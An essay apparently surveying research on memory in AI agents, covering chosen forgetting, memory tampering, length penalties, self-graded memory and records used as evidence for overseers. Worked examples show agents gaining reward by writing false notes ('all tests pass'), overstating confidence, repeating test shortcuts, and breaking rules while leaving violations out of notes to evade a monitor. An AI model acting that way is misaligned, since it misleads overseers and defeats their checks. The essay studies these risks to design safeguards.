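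All of this assumes that the later self knows the policy. A later self that wrongly assumed every empty record meant there had been nothing to record would always go ahead. In the example of Andrew's dogs, the reader doesn't know how often the manager deletes entries by mistake. If it did, it could at least answer "one" with less confidence.

### Choosing what to forget

Schlegel and Sun build the choice to forget into a general model. They start with a game in which everyone has perfect recall and give one player a pill, called X, that erases chosen memories. The pill follows these rules:

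- It affects what the player can distinguish later but doesn't directly change any payoffs.
- The player remembers having taken it and can't recover what it erased.
- The other players see the player take it.
- It can erase things the player already knows or prevent the player from remembering things that happen later.
- The player can take it only once.

The player remembers taking the pill, so X wouldn't help the earlier self in the project example if that self took the pill only after bad news. Remembering the pill would reveal the news. The earlier self would have to take it every time, before knowing whether the news was bad.

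The model's clearest application is the sale of information. Buyers want to inspect information before paying for it, but once they inspect it, they already have it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. If the buyer can commit to forget the information after declining to buy, the seller can safely show it.

Sometimes forgetting helps only when a whole group does it. In another example, a criminal gang demands money from a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, so that later victims will pay more. An owner who forgets the earlier killings alone gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners visibly forget, the gang can no longer build a reputation, and there is an equilibrium in which it accepts small payments.

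People can't take such a pill, but Schlegel and Sun argue that language models can do something similar. Separate instances of a model could each hold some private information, check one another's reasoning for leaks, and then delete the conversation. To make the deletion credible, developers could run the models in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its owner can't read. Outsiders can verify which program is running in it. Schlegel and Sun cite a test in which this protection slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by less than 7%.

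They also mention attacks that extract secrets from these environments by observing, for example, memory access patterns. Their paper contains worked examples but no experiments with language models, so it shows what credible forgetting could achieve but not how reliably current agents would do it.

### Algorithms for forgetful agents

The absent-minded driver's best plan takes a line of algebra to find, but larger problems are much harder. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that finding the best plan is NP-hard even if every decision looks the same to the agent and no path through the problem has more than three steps.

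In February 2026, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, published the first set of benchmarks for such problems. Its 61 problems are of three types:

- In simulation problems, an agent goes through tests that it can't distinguish from real use, and only an agent that passes them is deployed.
- In detection problems, an agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and has to forget whom it has rejected. One version resembles the game Battleship, played by someone who remembers hits but not misses.
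- Random problems have randomly generated choices and payoffs.

One simulation problem has an agent that earns 10 for bad behavior after deployment and 1 for good behavior. It faces up to two tests, each with probability 4/5, and earns nothing if it behaves badly in one. If it behaves well with probability *g* every time, its expected payoff is

$$(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g^2)(10 - 9g)$$

The first factor is the chance of reaching deployment. The payoff is highest, at 2.43, when the agent behaves well about 55% of the time. The tests therefore discourage bad behavior but don't eliminate it.

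Always behaving badly earns 2, and behaving well slightly more often lowers the payoff at first, so an algorithm that makes only small improvements would get stuck there. Plans like this pass Aumann, Hart and Perry's test because changing a single choice wouldn't help, but they aren't the best available.

Most of the algorithms in the study look for plans that pass this test, because they are much easier to find than the best plan. The researchers prefer regret matching, which keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current plan. It then chooses actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero.

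The driver's problem shows how RM+ works. The values of the two actions, summed over both exits and weighted by the chance of reaching them, are

$$v_{\text{continue}} = 4 - 2p, \qquad v_{\text{exit}} = 4p$$

At *p* = 1/2 these are 3 and 2, while the plan's average is 2.5. Continuing is 0.5 above the average, so its total is 0.5. Exiting is below the average, so its total is 0, and the next plan is to continue every time. That is too often, and the following plan is to continue only 20% of the time. The next two plans are to continue 65.6% and 66.4% of the time, close to the best plan's two thirds.

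The table compares RM+ with several other methods. Gurobi is a commercial solver that is guaranteed to find the best plan if it finishes. Gradient descent makes small changes in the direction that raises the payoff fastest, and AMSGrad is a version that adapts the size of its steps. The last column ranks eight methods on each problem by how well they converged, with 1 as the best.

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it had the best payoff | Average rank |
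|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% | 8.00 |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% | 5.08 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% | 3.35 |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% | 2.80 |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% | 2.70 |

Regret matching clearly beat ordinary gradient descent, but its advantage over AMSGrad is less clear. On a detection problem with 2.2 million positions, AMSGrad converged in 23 minutes to a payoff of 15.87. Regret matching took almost two and a half hours but reached 16.36. The researchers also favored AMSGrad by reporting the best of 27 settings for it, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune.

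The algorithms require a complete list of the possible situations, and no one can make such a list for an agent with a text memory. Tewolde and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning for problems too large to list.

### When something else changes the memory

An agent may also lose or gain memories without choosing to. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studies idealized agents with unlimited computing power whose memory is part of their environment. The environment can therefore change the memory, while the agent's program stays intact.

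An agent that always acts the same way in the same situation can sometimes prove that a memory is false. If its memory contains an action it would never have taken, something must have changed the record. But a memory can pass this check and still be false. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that lets the history grow, cuts off the latest part, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats the process. The agent never notices, because the recorded actions always match what it would have done.

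An agent with a reliable clock could detect missing time, but the environment could instead replace the agent's whole history with a false one of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue that the environment could do this without limit to agents that seek rewards or accurate predictions, because their behavior eventually becomes predictable enough to forge. They argue that it could do this only a limited number of times to an agent that always seeks new knowledge, because such an agent is harder to predict. Their arguments are informal, not full proofs.

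They do prove that an agent may need to act randomly. Suppose the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and gives a reward only if the agent's action differs from one it took earlier in that state. An agent without randomness always repeats the same action, so it never gets the reward. An agent that chooses randomly between two actions gets it half the time. Like the absent-minded driver, this agent benefits from randomizing because it can't tell one occasion from another.

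Randomness also makes forgery harder to detect. If an agent has some chance of taking any action in any situation, no recorded action can prove that its memory is false.

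## When reward favours leaving information out

Most trained memory systems reward an agent when its stored text improves a later answer, and give little or no reward for the accuracy of the record itself. Training therefore favors whatever text helps the model that reads it answer well, even if that text is incomplete or inaccurate. A length penalty further discourages storing information by deducting some reward for every fact included.

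### The incentive to control memory

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define what it means for an agent to have an incentive to influence something as a means to an end. Let *D* be the agent's decision, *X* a variable such as the contents of its memory, and *U* its total utility. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy π\*, some alternative decision *d* gives

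$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

Here pa with the superscript *D* is what the agent sees when it decides. The term with *X* and *d* in the subscript is the utility if *X* changed as it would under decision *d*, while the decision's other effects stayed the same. The definition isolates the part of the utility that passes through *X*.

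A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through *X* to a utility. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. The designers could remove that path by instead rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user.

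For a memory agent, the path is

$$\text{write decision} \to \text{memory} \to \text{answer} \to \text{reward}$$

The memory and the answer both lie on the causal path from the writer's decision to the reward. An easier question would also raise the reward, but the user's question is not on that path because the writer can't influence what the user asks. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* about a chess program, which would gain if its opponent resigned at once but can't make that happen.

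A path only makes an incentive possible, and the test doesn't measure how strong that incentive is. If the reader ignores the memory, nothing the writer does to it can affect the reward. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) checked whether memory matters in trained agents. It split each run at the point where saved files first replaced the agent's working history, making copies with intact memory, blank memory or memory from another task. Blanking the memory lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 points across four environments, and swapping it lowered the rate by 11.5 points. The contents of memory therefore do affect the reward in these agents.

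The definition covers a single decision, but memory involves at least two, writing and answering. One can hold fixed the rule the reader uses to answer and treat the reader as part of the environment. This suits systems that train a manager against a reader with fixed weights, but the resulting incentive holds only for that reader.

If the reader learns too, the best rule for each decision again depends on the rule for the other. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) calls this strategic relevance. Several pairs of policies may also be equally good. In the two-bit example, the writer could store A or its opposite, provided the reader knows which. Graphical tests also become less reliable. In an example from van Merwijk and colleagues, the graph suggests that a later decision maker needs to see an earlier choice, but seeing it has no value because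 the earlier decision maker can always make the same optimal choice.

### When an entry is worth keeping

Suppose the reward is the task score minus a penalty of λ for every token in memory. An entry of ℓ tokens matters in a share *p* of episodes, and when it matters it raises the score by *b*. On average it adds *pb*, but it costs λℓ in every episode. If the reader and the rest of the memory stay the same, keeping the entry pays when

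$$p\,b > \lambda\,\ell$$

As an illustration, take a penalty of 0.001 per token and two entries of 30 tokens each:

| Entry | Share of episodes | Benefit | Average gain | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fact | 5% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Keep |
| Safety instruction | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Drop |

The instruction might be never to delete emails without approval. If the agent lost it in deployment, a user could lose years of correspondence, but the calculation includes only the benefit counted in the training reward. Keeping the instruction would increase the expected reward if it mattered in more than 3% of training episodes, if it fit in fewer than 10 tokens, or if its benefit in the reward were greater than 3. The developers could also exempt it from the penalty.

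An agent could also omit the instruction because it never learned to keep it. Without the penalty, keeping it would increase the average reward by 0.01 per episode, but training might easily miss so rare a benefit. In a batch of 64 independent episodes, there is a 53% chance that none involves the instruction. More training could solve that problem, whereas with the penalty it would make the omission more reliable.

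A size limit has a similar effect, but only once the memory is full, when adding an entry means removing other text. The ordinary fact adds about 0.0013 reward per token and the instruction 0.0003, so using the space for the fact yields more reward. A penalty, by contrast, can make storing the instruction reduce total reward even when the memory is nearly empty.

A deletion test with a fixed reader can measure the benefit *b*, but only for one task at a time. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) reports each result for a specific memory and task, since a memory can help with one task and hurt another.

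When including text makes results worse, reward favours leaving it out even without a length penalty, so a short memory doesn't prove that the reward penalised length. In *Learning What to Remember*, Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026) trained a model to take notes on scientific papers for a fixed reader that extracted relations from the notes. The training objective had no length penalty, only a limit of 256 tokens, but the average note shrank from 202 tokens to 43. The share of extracted relations that were correct rose from 10.0% to 20.8%, and the reader found slightly more of the true relations.

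### How actual penalties set the price

The rule above charges the same for every token, but many systems don't. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, charge only for memory that exceeds a set fraction α of the conversation so far:

$$R = \text{answer score} - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \frac{T_M - \alpha T_S}{T_S}\right)$$

where *T* with the subscript *M* is the number of tokens in memory and *T* with the subscript *S* is the number in the conversation. Below the allowance, an extra entry is free, so even the rare safety instruction is worth keeping. Above it, each token costs λ divided by the length of the conversation.

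*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) also lets the agent keep a certain amount in memory without penalty, but it penalises only the longest memory in an episode. An entry that the agent drops before that peak does not add to the penalty. The agent is therefore pushed to shorten its memory when it is fullest, which may also be when the agent has the most to keep track of.

*CMI-Mem* (2026) describes a penalty that multiplies the reward instead of being subtracted from it. An extra token therefore lowers the reward by more when the rest of the memory is scoring well. CMI-Mem also penalizes repeated entries, to keep the model from exploiting duplicates.

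### A diagnostic agent that pays for full memory

In *Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent*, Li, Du and Guo (2026) reward an agent, SEA, for keeping its short-term memory small. SEA chooses a diagnosis for each patient from a list of 200. Its short-term memory holds up to *K* recent cases, and its long-term memory holds general rules it has drawn from older ones.

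A correct diagnosis earns 5 and a wrong one loses 5. The agent also loses 3 times the share of short-term slots that it has filled. The weights change over a sequence of patients:

$$r = w_d\, i\,(\pm 5) \;-\; w_m\,(1-i)\,\frac{3n}{K}$$

Here *i* rises from 0 to 1 over the sequence, *n* is the number of stored cases, and the two *w*'s are the maximum weights. The memory penalty dominates early on because Li and colleagues want the agent to start by condensing its experience into rules.

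Suppose both maximum weights are 1 and there are ten slots. The last column shows how much a stored case must raise the chance of a correct diagnosis in that round to offset the reward lost by filling its slot.

| Point in the sequence | Gain from a right instead of a wrong diagnosis | Cost of one slot | Required increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.27 | 27 points |
| 50% | 5 | 0.15 | 3 points |
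| 90% | 9 | 0.03 | 0.3 points |

The training method also compares attempts using only the current round's reward, so a stored case earns no credit for helping with a patient twenty rounds later. The agent can avoid the penalty by moving what it has learned into long-term rules, which aren't penalized, but the reward doesn't measure whether a rule preserves the detail that mattered. Li and colleagues warn that compressing too aggressively can discard rare signs that decide a diagnosis.

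In their tests, however, the penalty raised accuracy from 47% to 92%, with the same two memories in both versions. An agent trained without any memory scored 77%. Li and colleagues attribute the 47% score to noise from unmanaged memory. The agent had ten earlier cases and started afresh for each patient, so the results can't show whether it would lose a rare sign over a long sequence.

A second test did use a sequence of emergency-room patients, and SEA reached 72% accuracy, the highest of the systems compared. But accuracy doesn't show which details the agent discarded. One physician also rated SEA's reasoning and rules, giving them 3.9 out of 5 for clinical correctness and 2.6 for their connection to the patient's case. The low score for connection fits the researchers' aim of writing general rules, but the ratings give little information about what the rules left out.

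### When overstatement pays

A reward can also favor a false note over an honest one. Suppose a fixed reader acts only on notes marked "certain". Acting earns 1 if the note is true and loses 1 if it is false, and doing nothing earns 0. The writer is 70% sure that a user wants to move a meeting. If it writes "probably", the reader does nothing. If it writes "certain", the expected reward is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

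Overstating confidence increases reward because this reader is too cautious. Acting on a note is worthwhile whenever it is more than 50% likely to be true, so even a 51% guess is worth marking "certain". The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) points out that rewarding final answers doesn't directly constrain how faithful a memory is.

If the developers train the reader for the same reward, it can learn to act on "probably" too. An honest writer then also earns 0.4, the same as one that overstates. The pair would do just as well if "certain" came to mean "more likely than not", but the notes would mislead a person reading them.

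Joint training gives the writer and reader a reason to keep "certain" and "probably" distinct if later decisions depend on the difference. Suppose that in a tenth of cases, acting on a false note loses 4 instead of 1. Acting on the 70% note is then worth −0.5 in those cases. If a fixed reader acts on every "certain" note, labelling this one "certain" still earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.31 on average, compared with nothing for the honest label "probably". A jointly trained reader could act on "probably" only when the stakes are low, which earns 0.36, and take risky actions only on notes that really are certain.

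Fixed readers are common because they make the reward more stable. Memory-R2, for example, trains its writer with a fixed GPT-OSS-120B as the reader. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes the alternative of training both the writing and the answering. The reward for each memory-writing session is the average score of the answers in the same run.

Tang and colleagues compared training a writer and reader together with training the writer separately. At grouping mentions of the same item, a writer and reader trained together from an 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.9. A fixed reader of the same size scored 44.5 with notes from a separately trained writer. Those notes also helped five other readers, which suggests that their usefulness didn't depend on one particular reader. Neither result shows whether the notes overstated anything.

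The risk may appear only when a different model starts reading the memory. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) notes that a new model may interpret another model's notes differently. If a note overstates a claim as "certain", the wording that made a cautious model useful could lead its successor to take a risky action.

### Experiments that vary the reward

Few experiments change the reward and then measure what the agent stores, and most of those measure only length. The clearest is by Lidayan and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search for answers to several questions at once. Adding a length penalty cut the longest memory by more than half, with little or no change in scores. In a separate coding task, they rewarded the model for memories from which it could reconstruct its latest observation. Peak context use rose from 420 tokens to 601, and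 the share of tests passed rose from 45.5% to 47.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues found that Mem-α's compactness term, at its usual weight, reduced memory length for book summaries from 4,500 tokens to 2,200 but hardly changed it for other tasks. The same weight can therefore have very different effects, depending on how much of the text is worth keeping.

Tang and colleagues varied how far ahead the reward looks. Their method credits each rewrite with the improvement it brings to the current extraction and all later ones:

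$$MG_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N}\left(F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j}\right)$$

where *F* is the reader's score on passage *j* with the memory from after or before rewrite *t*. This was the only version that consistently beat having no memory on both of their tasks. A version that credited each rewrite only for the current passage often produced notes that helped immediately and hurt later. Another version rewarded the total later score without subtracting what the old memory would have earned. It also did worse, but Tang and colleagues prove that it has the same expected gradient as their method. That gap therefore reflects how well the agent learned, not what the reward paid for.

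*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to examining the contents of memory. It compares four extra training objectives for a running summary. Training the model to predict a reward-related label worked best, raising the score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 49.0, while training it to match the meaning of a reference summary lowered the score to 40.9. But the researchers checked individual claims in only one run, a baseline run selected afterward. In that run, the summary kept describing a pot as containing an unknown substance after repeated observations that it was empty. The claim eventually disappeared without a correction. One baseline run can't show how any of the objectives affects such errors.

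None of these results shows that a reward caused an agent to drop a rare but important instruction. A direct test would raise the length penalty while keeping the size limit, training tasks and reader the same, and count how many such instructions remain in memory. Losing these instructions more often than others would not by itself show that the reward was the cause, because Salle and colleagues found that ordinary prompted summaries also lose instructions about how to work far more often than instructions about what to build.

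## When the stored record is itself scored or inspected

A stored record can affect reward without helping a later answer if the record itself is judged. During training, a language model might rate the agent's notes. In everyday use, the agent might grade its own past work, or an overseer might read the notes to find out what it did. In an influence diagram, a judge whose verdict affects the reward adds a path from the memory to the utility that bypasses the reader's answer.

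Suppose a coding agent has run ten tests, skipped two slow ones, and now writes a note for its next session. Its reward is the score for the next session's work plus a quarter of a judge's rating of the note. An accurate note, "ten tests pass, two not run", raises the next session's expected score by 0.04, because the agent will then run the missing tests. The judge sees only the note and rates it 0.7, but would rate "all tests pass" 0.9. The false note loses 0.04 and gains 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so it earns more. In general, the better-looking version of a note pays when

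$$w\,(J_{\text{better-looking}} - J_{\text{accurate}}) > \Delta S$$

where *w* is the weight of the rating, *J* is the rating and Δ*S* is the loss in later task score. A judge that could see the test log would rate the false note lower and remove the advantage. AgeMem's reward also includes a rating of stored entries, but its judge sees the question and the expected answer.

### Agents that grade their own work

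*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from experience while their weights stay fixed. After each task, the agent stores the question, its own answer and a score. On later tasks, it sees some of these records and treats the high-scoring ones as examples to follow. Outside a benchmark, nobody supplies the correct answers, so the agent or a similar model has to assign the scores.

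These grades are too generous. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. The researchers didn't determine the correct answers the same way for every model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

Inflated scores do more harm in memory than in a single evaluation because they affect what the agent does next. Asadolahi and colleagues measure a stored episode's influence as how often the agent retrieves it times how much the agent trusts it, and an inflated score can raise both.

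In an example store of 80 correct episodes and 20 wrong ones, the retriever picks an episode scored 1 four times as often as one scored 0, and the agent trusts it twice as much. The table compares an accurate grader with one that gives every episode a 1.

| | Accurate scores | Inflated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong episodes' share of retrievals | 5.9% | 20% |
| Trust in a retrieved wrong episode | 0.5 | 1 |
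| Influence of wrong episodes | 0.029 | 0.2 |

Retrieval multiplies the influence of the wrong episodes by 3.4 and trust multiplies it by 2, for a combined factor of 6.8. If retrieval used only similarity and not the scores, the factor of 2 from trust would remain.

### What a checker needs

An obvious remedy is to have another model regrade the episodes. Let *U* be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The agent's grade differs from *U* by a bias *b*, and the checker's score differs from *U* by an error ν. Asadolahi and colleagues split the checker's error into a part that repeats the agent's bias and an unrelated part:

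$$\nu = \beta b + \eta$$

If the software moves each stored score toward the checker's score by the best possible amount, the share of the variance in the bias that it removes is

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)}{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)}$$

The variance of the bias *b* matters because a bias that was equal for all episodes would not change their ranking. Suppose the variance of η is a quarter of the variance of *b*. A checker that repeats none of the agent's bias (β = 0) can remove 80% of the variance of *b*, and one that repeats half of the bias can remove 50%. If β is 1 or more, any correction makes the scores worse.

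The researchers' Error-Independence Assumption requires that a checker's scores track the truth and that its errors be uncorrelated with the agent's bias. They describe this condition as necessary, but by their own formula, a checker whose errors are partly correlated with that bias still helps, though to a lesser extent.

They tested several checkers on 300 episodes from Claude Haiku 4.5. Before any correction, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with correctness.

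| Checker | Correlation of its errors with the agent's bias | Correlation of its scores with correctness | Stored scores' correlation with correctness afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering repeatedly | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Same model, told to be critical | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Model that looks up outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

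Averaging several judges didn't help much because they tended to make the same mistakes. Rescaling all the scores can't help either, since a right and a wrong episode with the same score would still be tied.

The checker with outside evidence was the most accurate and also nearly independent, so this experiment can't show how much of its success came from independence. It does show that a more capable model is a poor substitute for new evidence.

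### Results on database questions

Asadolahi and colleagues also tested complete agents on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing SQL database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes and saw their scores. The same model planned, wrote the query and graded it.

In the corrected version, called LUCID, the software looked for signs of a bad query that it could detect without knowing the right answer:

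- The query crashed, timed out or gave different results when repeated.
- It returned nothing although the question called for an answer.
- It searched for a name that did not appear in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied it from another episode.

When the software found such a sign, it lowered the episode's score from 1 to 0 and left the text unchanged. About 90% of the flagged episodes were wrong, so the correction helps on average unless the harm from demoting a correct episode is more than nine times the benefit of demoting a wrong one.

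The agent answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with corrected scores. The last two figures are averages over two runs, in which the correction added 1.9 and 3.9 points. The average gain of 2.9 points is about 44 questions. The inflated scores therefore reduced the benefit of memory but did not make it worse than having none.

The runs also show how errors build up. The agent accepted 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its correct ones. Its error rate was 32% when all the retrieved episodes were correct, and rose by 0.38 points for each percentage point of them that were wrong. If *p* is the share of wrong episodes among those it trusts, the next value of *p* is

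$$p' = \frac{0.76\,e}{0.76\,e + 0.90\,(1-e)}, \qquad e = 0.32 + 0.38\,p$$

Starting from *p* = 0, the share of wrong episodes rises to 28%, then 39%, then 43%, and settles at 45%. Without the feedback it would stay at 28%. The researchers observed 42%. They took the inputs to the formula from the same runs, so the comparison is a consistency check and not a forecast. Still, the result fits the claim that reuse multiplies the error.

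### Shortcuts that persist through memory

A memory can also preserve a bad method that earns a good score. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) placed shortcuts in text games that let an agent win without playing as intended. Software could reliably detect when an agent used one. In one experiment, agents played ten games in a row and kept the full history of the earlier ones.

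Three of the five models studied took the shortcut in this setting, usually after several games. A model that had taken it once almost always took it again. The other two models never took it.

Roth and colleagues call this behavior addictive, but a simpler explanation is that a model that has found a shortcut no longer has to search for one. It may therefore repeat the shortcut without becoming any more willing to cheat. Erasing the first use of the shortcut from the history and continuing the run would help distinguish the two explanations. The sample was also small, at 20 runs per model on one game, and the agents kept everything instead of choosing what to write down.

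The result still matters for agents that store their successes. If an episode is scored only on its outcome, a win by shortcut scores as well as an honest one, and a later session may copy the shortcut. The rates may already be out of date. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat.

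### Records as evidence for overseers

Overseers need to know what an agent is doing and, after an incident, what it did. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Accurate notes from the agent could help, but training that penalizes the agent for what it writes may change its notes without changing its behavior.

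Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accident of this kind, in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer. The report analyzes the effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent. Someone counting those terms would have thought the model was improving.

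Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant in a similar run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

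The finding concerns reasoning text, so it applies to stored notes only by analogy. In both cases, the same model acts and describes its actions, and a penalty on the description can teach it to leave things out. But notes are also used later, and if a future session needs a note to repeat a shortcut, the task reward favors keeping the note while the penalty favors removing it. The agent might then describe the shortcut in harmless-sounding words, which would mislead an overseer more than leaving it out would.

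No published experiment appears to penalize the contents of an agent's memory notes in training and then measure whether the notes still match its conduct. The nearest evidence is in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026), where an automatic memory auditor reduced from 71% to 34% the share of runs in which unwanted goals carried over to a later session. TrustMem trains on a verifier's score, but the verifier compares memory entries with a text the agent has read, not with what the agent has done.

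### Leaving the record out of the reward

The simplest response is to stop scoring what the record contains. Google's comparison run supports this, but three problems remain.

Training on other text can also affect the stored record. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes how penalizing a model for mentioning cheating in its final output can also make it mention cheating less in its reasoning, even as it continues to cheat. The same weights produce the agent's notes, so the effect could plausibly reach them too. Even a penalty unrelated to cheating may have a similar effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with a penalty for drifting from their original behavior took shortcuts while their reasoning described honest work.

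If overseers discover bad conduct through an agent's record, penalizing the conduct also penalizes recording it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Suppose a violation adds 2 to the agent's reward and detection subtracts 5. The monitor detects 20% of violations that the agent leaves out of its notes and 80% of those it records.

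| Agent's choice | Expected reward from the violation |
|---|---|
| No violation | 0 |
| Violation, recorded in the notes | 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 |
| Violation, left out of the notes | 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 |

The agent gets the most reward by breaking the rule and leaving the violation out of its notes, even though nobody rates those notes. Developers could avoid this by using the notes only to investigate incidents and never to set rewards.

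Banning the scoring of records can make an agent's answers worse, as happened with TrustMem when its training left out the verifier's score. A complete ban may also be unnecessary. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's safety team, describes a framework for identifying when developers can train on reasoning text without making it much harder to read. It is not yet known whether the framework would work for memory notes.

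### Keeping an unedited log

Software can also record every action in a log that the agent can't change. In the example above, if the log let the monitor detect 80% of violations regardless of what the notes contained, a violation would earn −2 whether or not the agent recorded it. The agent would no longer gain by breaking the rule or by leaving the violation out of its notes.

A log proves only what the software recorded. It can show that the agent never ran a test, but not why, and recording an agent's false statement does not make it true. Logs also grow quickly and keep private information that users may want deleted.

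An unedited record may also be a poor working memory. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, had agents answer questions from a store, add their answers to it and delete nothing. When 90% of the entries were false at the start, 173 of 220 runs ended with a store dominated by false entries, 39 ended with a mostly clean one and 8 fell in between. These agents retrieved entries at random. When the researchers ranked entries by similarity instead, the share of runs that ended badly changed by 50 percentage points, so the exact numbers don't carry over to ordinary systems. The experiment is still a reason to keep the log as evidence and give the agent a separate working memory.

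### Using independent checks

A checker can compare the agent's notes with a log of its actions. If a note claims that all tests passed, the checker can look for the test results in the log. Rewarding notes that pass this check encourages accuracy on the points checked, but the checker must also look for important events that the notes omit.

An agent's own earlier entries are a poor standard for judging new ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a consistency filter on new entries drove the share of false ones to 99.3% for every model, because it favored the false majority. Labels showing an entry's source helped only if they were correlated with the truth. Checks made early in a run, before false entries could multiply, helped more than the same number of checks made later.

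An agent can learn to fool even an independent checker once the checker's verdict affects training. Baum argues that better monitors help but leave the agent with a reason to evade them, and that more training can make it better at doing so. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that models gained more control over what they reveal in written reasoning after reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, and the same may happen with stored notes. Developers can keep some checks out of training and use them only for testing, much as Jia and colleagues tested their learned critic by deleting the entries it rated highly. If the notes pass the checks used in training but fail the others, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the checker instead of keeping an accurate record.
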